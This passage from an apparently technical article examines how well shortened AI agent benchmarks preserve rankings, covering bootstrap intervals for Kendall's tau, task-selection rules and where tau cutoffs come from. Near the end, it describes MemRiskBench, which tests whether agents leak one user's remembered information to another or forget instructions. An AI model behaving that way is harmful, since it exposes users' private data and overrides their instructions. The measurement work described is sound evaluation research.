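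Errors concentrated in a few agents come close to this limit. Suppose 1 in 20 agents is a top agent that drops to the bottom in the cheap evaluation because its scaffold breaks, while the others keep their order. Tau is 0.81 in a very large group. But 49% of random groups of 14 contain no such agent, so their tau is 1 and an evaluator would see no sign of the problem. Another 36% contain one and have a tau of 0.71, and the rest have a tau below 0.50. The standard deviation of tau across groups of 14 is 0.21.

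### The bootstrap

The bootstrap avoids the assumption of normal scores by treating the data as a stand-in for the population they came from. To estimate the uncertainty of a tau from 14 agents, an evaluator can resample the agents:

1. List the 14 agents with their scores on the full benchmark and on the shortened one.
2. Draw 14 agents at random from the list, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
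3. Calculate tau-b for the drawn agents.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% as the limits of a 95% interval.

Using tau-b in step 3 matters even if the original rankings have no ties. A resample of 14 agents contains only about nine different ones on average, and copies of the same agent tie in both rankings. These ties would make tau-a about 7% too low on average, but tau-b corrects for them.

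The method is weak in small groups because it can only resample errors already in the data. If 14 agents have a tau of 1, so does every resample, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. In case 2 of the eight-agent example, 34% of resamples leave out P, and tau is 1 in all of them.

An evaluator can also resample tasks while keeping the agents fixed. For each resample, the evaluator draws tasks with replacement, then recalculates every agent's scores on the full and shortened benchmarks, and then tau. This requires each agent's result on each task, whereas resampling agents requires only each agent's two scores.

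Resampling tasks estimates how much tau would change if the same agents attempted other tasks of the same kind, while resampling agents estimates how much it would change for other agents of the same kind on the same tasks. A company choosing among five particular agents needs to resample tasks. A benchmark operator who plans to use a shortened benchmark for future agents needs to resample agents, and probably tasks as well.

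Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) resample both models and tasks in *RideWay*, a benchmark for agents that book rides for simulated customers. They compare the success rates of 24 models on 58 tasks with an efficiency score from 14 of those tasks, which deducts points for unnecessary messages and tool calls. Rho is 0.785, and resampling the 24 models 10,000 times gives a 90% interval from 0.521 to 0.933. For the leaderboard, they resample the 14 tasks. They describe the leaderboard as a coarse grouping because the intervals of neighbouring models overlap.

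Among the 12 models with the highest efficiency scores, Han and colleagues find a rho of −0.161, with an interval from −0.664 to 0.420. The data are compatible with a fairly strong negative relationship, none, or a moderate positive one. Bonett and Wright's formula gives similar 90% intervals, 0.57 to 0.90 for the 24 models and −0.61 to 0.37 for the 12. For these data, the choice of method affects the interval much less than the number of models does.

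*TerraBench* (2026), which tests agents on Earth-system data, resamples only tasks. It draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, recalculates each model's average score, and repeats this 2,000 times. It keeps all the steps within a task together because they are not independent. To compare two models, it resamples their per-task score differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads Qwen3.5-35B by 0.193 on one measure, with a 95% interval from 0.172 to 0.214. The interval is narrow because it compares two particular models on many tasks, and it would be no wider if the benchmark had tested only those two.

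*TerraBench* estimates uncertainty in scores, and the same resamples would give an interval for a rank correlation, but readers need to know what the resampling held fixed. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) resamples questions and then the recorded attempts at each question, but keeps the same six models. It states that its intervals do not describe a wider population of models.

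Adding tasks narrows only the interval that comes from resampling tasks. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared automatic measures of summary quality with human judgments. The intervals from resampling documents became narrower when the automatic measures scored each system on more documents. An interval meant to cover other systems would still be wide if there were only a few systems to resample. An earlier study, *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021), found in simulations that resampling systems and documents together gave the intervals that generalized best to new data.

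Some papers use the word "bootstrap" for a different procedure. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) test how well a few datasets reproduce the ranking of machine-learning models obtained from many datasets. They vary the pool of datasets and the pool of models separately, each time taking 200 random subsets that contain 80% of the pool, drawn without replacement. This is subsampling, which produces less variation than an ordinary bootstrap. For a simple average, the standard deviation across 80% subsamples is √(0.2/0.8), or half, of the usual standard error. Their bands are useful for comparing ways of choosing datasets, but they aren't ordinary confidence intervals.

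Even so, allowing for this uncertainty greatly changes Gusev and Zaytsev's recommendations. For models that classify time series, the median method needed 5 datasets for its average rho to reach 0.90, but 11 for the lower limit of its interval to do so. For language tasks, the number rose from 5.5 to 12. For recommender systems, where they had only nine models, the average reached 0.90 with 15 datasets, but the lower limit did not reach it even with 20.

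### Comparing two taus

A paired bootstrap, rather than separate intervals, is the right way to test whether PTA-IRT beats variational inference, because both methods ranked the same models against the same reference. If a model is hard to place, both methods may misplace it, and the difference between their taus is then more stable than either tau. The paired bootstrap therefore calculates both taus on each resample and records the difference.

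*Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors* (2026) found in simulations that the paired bootstrap for tau is too conservative when there are few observations or the two predictors have a lot in common, so it misses real differences. Both conditions apply to two methods that predict the scores of 14 agents from the same benchmark. A test based on swapping the two predictors' values kept its intended error rate and detected more real differences than the bootstrap at every sample size.

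We can't learn much from any statistical test when the lead is one pair, though. On SWE-bench Full and SWE-bench Pro, PTA-IRT would tie with variational inference if one of the 91 pairs had been ranked the other way, and noise in the models' scores could easily cause that.

### Very small test groups

Each tau can be computed from far fewer agents than the study includes. In one test, Ndzomga used a random 80% of the agents to select tasks and calculated the coefficients on the other 20%, repeating this 100 times for each benchmark. The table shows the size of the 20% group, rounded to the nearest whole number.

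| Benchmark | All agents | Agents in a 20% test group | Pairs | Effect of one inversion on tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (programming contests) | 13 | 3 | 3 | 0.667 |
| Online Mind2Web | 22 | 4 | 6 | 0.333 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 28 | 6 | 15 | 0.133 |
| CoreBench Hard | 38 | 8 | 28 | 0.071 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 101 | 20 | 190 | 0.011 |

With three agents and no ties, tau can only be 1, 0.333, −0.333 or −1. A subset that contained no information would still get a tau of 1 by chance in one test group out of six. A tau of 0.80 can only be an average over several groups.

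To see what such an average means, suppose that the shortened USACO benchmark swaps six separate pairs of neighbours and leaves the thirteenth agent in place. Tau for all 13 agents is then 1 − 12/78 = 0.846. Of the 286 possible groups of three agents, 220 are in the right order and 66 include one swapped pair. A single test group therefore has a tau of 1 about 77% of the time and 0.333 about 23% of the time.

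The average over all 286 groups is 0.846, the same as the tau for all 13 agents, because every pair of agents appears in the same number of groups. Averaging over many random splits is therefore a sound way to estimate tau, but it doesn't add information about agents outside these 13. One hundred test groups of three contain 300 pairs but only 78 different ones, so each pair appears about four times. The average would barely change if Ndzomga used 1,000 splits, and a narrow range around it would show only that he had used enough splits.

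Averaging over small groups does not recover rho in the same way. In this example, rho is 0.967 for all 13 agents but averages only 0.885 over the 286 groups of three.

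## How well do shortened agent benchmarks preserve rankings, and what is good enough?

Ndzomga tested shortened versions of eight agent benchmarks (Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven from HAL). They cover programming, web browsing, customer service, general assistance and scientific computing. The number of agents ranges from 13 on USACO to 101 on Terminal-Bench. His rule keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed.

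The rule comes from item response theory. In its simplest model, one attempt at a task gives p(1 − p) units of information about an agent's ability, where p is the chance of passing. This is highest at 50% and falls to half its maximum at about 15% and 85%. Ndzomga chose a narrower band than the 15–85% this suggests because he wanted to cut about half of the tasks, and he chose it before looking at the results. He then checked other bands. On average over seven benchmarks, the 10–90% band removed about 30% of the tasks and kept rho at about 0.98, while the 30–70% band removed 60% and had a rho of 0.95. The 45–55% band removed 90%, but rho was lower and varied more between benchmarks.

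At median prices, the rule saves about $447 per agent across six HAL benchmarks, including $189 on Online Mind2Web. The savings start only after five to ten agents have attempted every task, and Ndzomga estimates that a stable selection needs closer to fifteen.

### Testing on agents that played no part in the selection

If an agent's own results help to choose the tasks, the test flatters the subset. Ndzomga therefore always set some agents aside, chose the tasks from the others' results, and then predicted the full scores of the agents he had set aside. He did this in five ways:

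- **Leave-one-agent-out** sets aside one agent at a time until every agent has had its turn.
- **Within-scaffold** testing does the same among agents that share a scaffold.
- **Random splits** set aside a random fifth of the agents, 100 times.
- **Leave-one-scaffold-out** sets aside every agent that uses a particular scaffold, so the tasks come only from agents with other scaffolds. It covers seven benchmarks because all but one of the USACO agents share a scaffold.
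- **Temporal** testing follows the order of submission and predicts each agent from those that came before it.

A round that sets aside one agent produces only one predicted score, so there are no pairs of agents from which to compute tau. Because Ndzomga's formulas compare the agents' predicted order with their actual order, the ranking has to combine predictions from many rounds. On CoreBench Hard, the 38 predicted scores from 38 rounds form a single ranking.

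The agents in such a ranking may not all be scored on the same task list. Suppose 12 of the 38 agents passed a task. If the agent set aside failed it, 12 of the other 37 passed (32.4%), and the rule keeps the task. If the agent set aside passed it, 11 of the other 37 passed (29.7%), and the rule drops the task. A real leaderboard would use one fixed list, so its ranking could differ a little from the one in the study.

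The table gives Ndzomga's results. "Best" is the result from whichever of six selection methods did best on each benchmark, and "average" is the mean over the six methods.

| Test | Rho, best / average | Tau, best / average | R², best / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-agent-out | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.74 |
| Within-scaffold | 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.65 |
| Temporal | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.52 |
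| Leave-one-scaffold-out | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.50 |
| Random splits | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.46 |

R² measures how well the subset predicts the scores themselves. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score, and negative for worse ones. The best R² falls from 0.90 to 0.54 across the five tests, while the best tau stays between 0.80 and 0.87.

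Ndzomga's explanation is that an agent's full score is roughly a linear function of its subset score, plus some error, so a new scaffold can shift the scores without changing the order. On Online Mind2Web, R² was negative for unfamiliar scaffolds while rho stayed above 0.90. But unfamiliar agents can't explain the whole drop in R², because R² is lowest for the random splits. The test groups in those splits are often very small, and if a group's scores happen to be close together, even small prediction errors produce a low R².

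The "best" figures are somewhat optimistic because an evaluator has to pick a method before seeing which one performs best. The averages are too pessimistic because they include a method that keeps only the hardest tasks and has a mean rho of 0.638. The 30–70% rule alone has a mean rho, excluding SciCode, of 0.947 in leave-one-agent-out testing, 0.931 for unfamiliar scaffolds and 0.949 in temporal testing. If scores are normally distributed, these correspond to taus of about 0.77 to 0.80, so the headline figure is about right for the 30–70% rule.

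The rule fails on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, where its mean rho is 0.736. Only four of SciCode's 65 tasks are in the 30–70% band. If each of the 24 agents attempts those four tasks once, only five scores are possible and at least 46 of the 276 pairs of agents must tie. Ndzomga leaves SciCode out of his main results for the rule, which raises the rule's mean rho across benchmarks from 0.91 to 0.94. He advises widening the band if it contains fewer than 10% of the tasks, and not using the method on benchmarks as skewed as SciCode.

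### Is the rule better than choosing tasks at random?

Random subsets of the same size are the natural comparison because choosing them requires no earlier results. The next table orders the benchmarks by the average Spearman correlation between pairs of tasks, which measures how similarly agents rank from task to task. The rhos are averages over the different tests, and the random column also shows the standard deviation across 100 draws.

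| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Correlation between tasks | Rho, 30–70% rule | Rho, random subsets | Worst random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.30 | 0.980 | 0.980 ± 0.003 | 0.962 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 20 of 50 | 0.29 | 0.920 | 0.903 ± 0.026 | 0.695 |
| USACO | 81 of 307 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.924 ± 0.033 | 0.700 |
| GAIA | 77 of 165 | 0.15 | 0.946 | 0.938 ± 0.015 | 0.872 |
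| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.12 | 0.736 | 0.364 ± 0.147 | −0.189 |
| CoreBench Hard | 14 of 45 | 0.10 | 0.901 | 0.780 ± 0.050 | 0.588 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 27 of 50 | 0.08 | 0.944 | 0.860 ± 0.038 | 0.708 |
| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.03 | 0.921 | 0.808 ± 0.062 | 0.543 |

On Terminal-Bench, the rule and the random subsets have the same mean rho, and even the worst random subset reached 0.962. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, USACO and GAIA, the rule's lead is smaller than one standard deviation of the random draws, so a random draw would often have done as well. The rule is clearly better on CoreBench Hard, TAU-bench Airline and Online Mind2Web, the three benchmarks whose tasks agree least on the order of the agents. This makes sense, because when tasks mostly agree, it matters little which ones an evaluator keeps.

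Half of the rule's total lead across the eight benchmarks comes from SciCode, where Ndzomga says not to use it. His best argument against random selection is that its results vary. An evaluator draws one subset, not 100, and on Online Mind2Web that subset could have had a rho of 0.54.

Keeping only the easiest tasks preserves rankings almost as well as the rule does, with a mean rho of 0.894 compared with 0.910, so we can't conclude from these results that the middle of the difficulty range is special. The two methods choose identical tasks on SciCode and CoreBench Hard, and their choices overlap by over 90% on two other benchmarks. They differ most on USACO, where only 14% of the tasks overlap and rho is 0.938 for the rule and 0.861 for the easiest tasks. Ndzomga concludes that most of the benefit comes from dropping the hardest tasks.

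Other studies find that random subsets do well. Hardy and colleagues drew random tasks from several benchmarks, averaged each model's results, and compared the ranking with the one from the complete data. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the mean rho was 0.932 and the estimated cost was 82% lower. With 30 tasks, the mean rho was 0.976. For She and Lin's production agent, the best fixed subsets beat random ones by a few hundredths of tau, but one method of choosing fixed subsets estimated pass rates less accurately than random sampling at every size from 20 to 200 questions.

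### How much of the agreement is built in?

An agent's results on the subset also count toward its full score, so the two scores would agree to some extent even if those results were unrelated to the agent's results on the other tasks.

We can calculate how much. Suppose that agents' results on different tasks were completely unrelated. The full score is then the sum of two independent parts, the subset and the rest, and the correlation between the subset and the full score is

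R = √(variance from the subset/variance from all tasks)

If all tasks vary equally between agents, a random third of a benchmark has R = √(1/3) = 0.58. For normally distributed scores, this gives a rho of 0.56 and a tau of 0.39. The subset would put about 70% of agent pairs in the right order, even though it doesn't help predict an agent's results on any task outside it.

The figure is higher for the tasks that Ndzomga's rule selects, because results on those tasks vary most between agents. A pass/fail result with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), the same quantity as the information in item response theory. Suppose the rule selects 15 of a benchmark's 45 tasks, with an average variance of 0.23, and the other 30 have pass rates of 10% or 90%, with a variance of 0.09. The selected tasks then produce 56% of the total variance, which gives an R of 0.75, a rho of 0.73 and a tau of 0.54.

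These proportions are similar to those of CoreBench Hard, where random subsets reached a rho of 0.780 and the rule reached 0.901. Both are well above the built-in values of 0.56 and 0.73, so the tasks do have something in common. But the built-in values differ by 0.17, more than the 0.12 by which the rule beat random selection. On this benchmark, the rule may have done better mainly because its tasks determine more of the full score, not because they measure ability better.

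Setting agents aside keeps their results out of the choice of tasks, but it doesn't solve this problem because their results on the chosen tasks still count towards their full scores. The shared luck described earlier adds to the agreement.

Whether the overlap between the subset and the full benchmark matters depends on the evaluator's purpose. It is a legitimate help in reproducing a published full-benchmark ranking, because the subset's tasks count toward the full score. An evaluator who wants to know which agent is better at this kind of work should compare the subset's ranking with the ranking on tasks outside it.

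### Three more benchmarks with short versions

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, compared rankings from two sets of tasks that don't overlap. Their benchmark has 240 tasks that test how an agent behaves in a team, such as whether it refuses an unsafe shortcut or shares information a colleague needs. They published 160 of the tasks and kept 80 private. Across 25 configurations of 19 models, the rankings from the two sets had a tau of 0.87, so about 20 of the 300 pairs of configurations were ordered differently.

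Wu and colleagues also built a short version with 40 of the public tasks, which needs 17% of the runs. A search added tasks one at a time, each time choosing the one that best reproduced the full score. Tau was 0.94 on the 25 configurations that guided the search. When they chose the tasks using half of the configurations and tested them on the other half, over 40 repeats, tau fell to 0.89. Random subsets of the same size, also balanced across the types of teamwork, had a tau of 0.88, so the search put about one more pair in every 200 in the right order. It helped slightly more with the scores, where the average error was 3.3 points instead of 3.5. In all of these comparisons, the full score includes the tasks in the subset.

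*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed and cost of agents that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. Its short version of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, has 50 of the 295 tasks and takes 15% of the time. An algorithm picks tasks so that the pattern of results across agents resembles that on the whole benchmark. To set the number of tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues left out one agent at a time and looked for the smallest size with a rho of at least 0.95. The next smaller and next larger sizes also had to reach 0.95, to guard against a lucky result.

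The procedure is careful, but it uses only nine configurations for OSWorld and seven for its successor, OSWorld 2.0. If there are no ties, a rho of 0.95 allows three swaps between neighbours among the 36 pairs that nine agents form, but only one among the 21 pairs that seven agents form. On OSWorld 2.0 the procedure kept 52 of 63 tasks, so it saved little.

The check on neighbouring sizes also shows how unstable the score estimates are. With 50 OSWorld tasks, the average error for partial-credit scores was 2.16 points, compared with 4.02 for random subsets balanced by difficulty. But the error was 4.36 with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51, so the advantage at 50 may be mostly luck. The selected tasks have since been used to rank 56 configurations, several of them very close. For example, GPT-6 Astra at very high reasoning effort and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort both score 91.6%. A test on nine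 configurations gives little evidence of how well 50 tasks separate agents like these.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares scaffolds for coding agents on 350 software bugs in eight groups of programming languages. Its short version has 80 bugs, ten from each group, spread over four levels of difficulty, and costs about a quarter as much. The researchers chose these bugs using 21 combinations of scaffold and model, and penalised subsets that reversed the order of two combinations.

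Zheng and colleagues then tested six new combinations, five of them with models not used in the selection. Unlike most studies, they ran these agents again on the short version instead of reusing results from the full one. All 15 pairs kept their order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a subset that puts 95% of pairs in the right order would order six agents perfectly about half the time. All six pass rates were also within 1.7 points of those on the full benchmark. Judging by the variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified, chance alone should move a score on 80 tasks by about 2 to 4 points, so another rerun would probably show larger differences.

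### Where the cutoffs come from

The best-known cutoff is a tau of 0.9, which comes from research on search engines. Scoring a search engine requires people to judge which documents are relevant to each query, and they often disagree. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether this disagreement changes the ranking of search systems. According to slides from NIST, the American standards agency that runs the TREC evaluations, three people independently judged the documents for each of 48 queries from TREC-4, and the researchers ranked the systems again under different combinations of these judgments.

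*Overview of EIREX 2010* (Urbano, Marrero and colleagues, 2012) reports that, of the documents at least one of two assessors called relevant, both chose only 30% to 49%. Yet tau between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.841 to 0.996 and averaged 0.938. Replacing one competent assessor with another therefore changed the order of about 3% of pairs on average, and up to 8%. Voorhees concluded that two evaluations with a tau of at least 0.9 are equivalent for practical purposes, because the reference isn't precise enough to tell them apart.

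The 0.9 threshold is thus a rounded noise ceiling for one set of systems and one measure. Urbano and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 search engines built by students. Tau between the rankings from two equally valid sets of judgments averaged 0.926 for their main measure, close to Voorhees's result, but 0.868 for the share of relevant documents among the first ten and 0.739 for a measure that depends only on the position of the first relevant document. With that last measure, the tau between rankings based on two students' judgments would usually fall below 0.9.

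Researchers still use the number without measuring the ceiling again. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* is an example from 2026.

 

A study of two Portuguese document collections replaced human relevance judgments with those of an AI judge, got taus of 0.90 to 0.93, and counted the rankings as equivalent under Voorhees's criterion. However, that cutoff comes from TREC-4 rather than from disagreement among people judging these documents. Clarke and Dietz also found that weak systems that are easy to tell apart can inflate tau. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) follows Voorhees's reasoning more closely. It compares rankings under two sets of judgments, finds taus above 0.99, and points out that changing assessors makes a larger difference than switching between the two sets.

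For agents, the closest equivalent to a second assessor is a second full run. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the rankings from complete reruns had a tau of 0.79 to 0.86, so even a full rerun would fail a cutoff of 0.9. When the subset's scores come from the same runs as the full scores, the same cutoff may be too easy to meet, because part of the agreement comes from the shared results.

Some people also treat a tau of 0.7 to 0.8 as acceptable for coding agents, but this range is hard to trace to any experiment. Reruns in Liu and colleagues' data reached roughly this range, so it is a plausible standard for fresh runs on a benchmark that noisy. It is less impressive for subsets scored from stored results, where PTA-IRT reached 0.84 to 0.96 on four coding benchmarks with a tenth of the tasks.

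Ndzomga uses a cutoff for a different purpose, to tell operators when to choose new tasks. His cutoff, a rho of 0.75, is close to the 0.736 that his rule achieved on SciCode, so operators choose new tasks only when the subset does about as badly as it did on SciCode, the one benchmark he excluded. Whether rho falls below the cutoff also depends on how many agents the operator runs in full. A single swap between neighbours lowers rho to 0.50 with three agents, which triggers a new selection, but only to 0.80 with four, which does not.

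The table converts each cutoff into the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order, out of the 300 pairs that 25 agents form. The conversion assumes no ties and, for the two cutoffs that use rho, normally distributed scores.

| Cutoff | Share of pairs in the wrong order | Wrong pairs among 25 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tau of 0.9 (Voorhees) | 5% | 15 |
| Rho of 0.95 (Aggarwal and colleagues) | about 8% | about 24 |
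| Tau of 0.8 | 10% | 30 |
| Tau of 0.7 | 15% | 45 |
| Rho of 0.75 (Ndzomga) | about 21% | about 63 |

### What no rank correlation covers

Passing any of these cutoffs does not guarantee that the subset picks the right winner. If only the top two of ten agents swap places, tau is still 0.956. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots and simulated bodies from recorded data. They are not language-model agents, but the study measured how often a subset changes the winner. The winner on a random subset of ten datasets differed from the winner on all 57 datasets 24.7% of the time, and with subsets of 20 it differed 15.5% of the time. Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar problem when they looked at the trade-off between speed and performance. Three of their nine OSWorld configurations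 were on the frontier, meaning that no other configuration was both faster and better, but the short version identified only two of them.

A shortened benchmark can also preserve rankings well but give scores that are too inaccurate to compare with a pass mark. The short version from Wu and colleagues has a tau of 0.94, but its score for one configuration is 11.1 points away from the full score. If a company accepts only agents that score at least 60%, an error of that size could admit an agent whose full score is 50%. The 30–70% rule makes raw scores even harder to compare with a pass mark, because it removes the tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails. Ndzomga therefore tells operators to publish rankings from the short version, not its raw scores, and advises against the method when people need to know an agent's absolute ability. If they need a score, he recommends predicting the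 full-benchmark score and giving a confidence interval.

Rare but serious failures can also disappear when a benchmark gets shorter. In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) test whether agents misuse what they remember from earlier sessions, for example by revealing one user's information to another or by forgetting an instruction not to do something. They run 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks, on five small language models. They call the two models with the lowest pass rates high-risk and check whether a subset of 24 episodes identifies the same two.

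| How the 24 episodes were chosen | Rho with the full ranking | Share of high-risk models found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.733 | 60% |
| Equal numbers for each risk | 0.698 | 34.5% |
| By difficulty | 0.821 | 100% |
| By clustering similar episodes | 0.962 | 50% |
| By Jiang and colleagues' own method | 0.975 | 100% |

Clustering has a much higher rho than selection by difficulty but finds only half of the high-risk models. (The paper's text and table attribute these misses to different clustering methods.) With five models, swapping third and fourth place is enough to miss a high-risk model, yet it leaves rho at 0.90. The high-risk label is also fragile. By the published pass counts, the three weakest models passed 71, 78 and 81 of the 120 episodes, so only three episodes separate a high-risk model from one that isn't. Jiang and colleagues' method has an advantage in this comparison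 because it chooses episodes to maximise rho and the detection of high-risk models, and the table scores it on both.

A more serious problem is that an overall ranking can hide what kind of risk an agent poses. Qwen2.5-1.5B passed only 1 of the 24 episodes about leaking information between users, but all 24 about remembering constraints. Phi-3.5-mini did best on leaks, with 10 passes, and worst on constraints, with 21. Jiang and colleagues left out Qwen2.5-1.5B and selected 24 episodes using the other four models. The subset preserved those four models' ranking perfectly, with a rho of 1, but 20 of its episodes were about conflicting memories, leaving one for each of the other four risks, including leaks.
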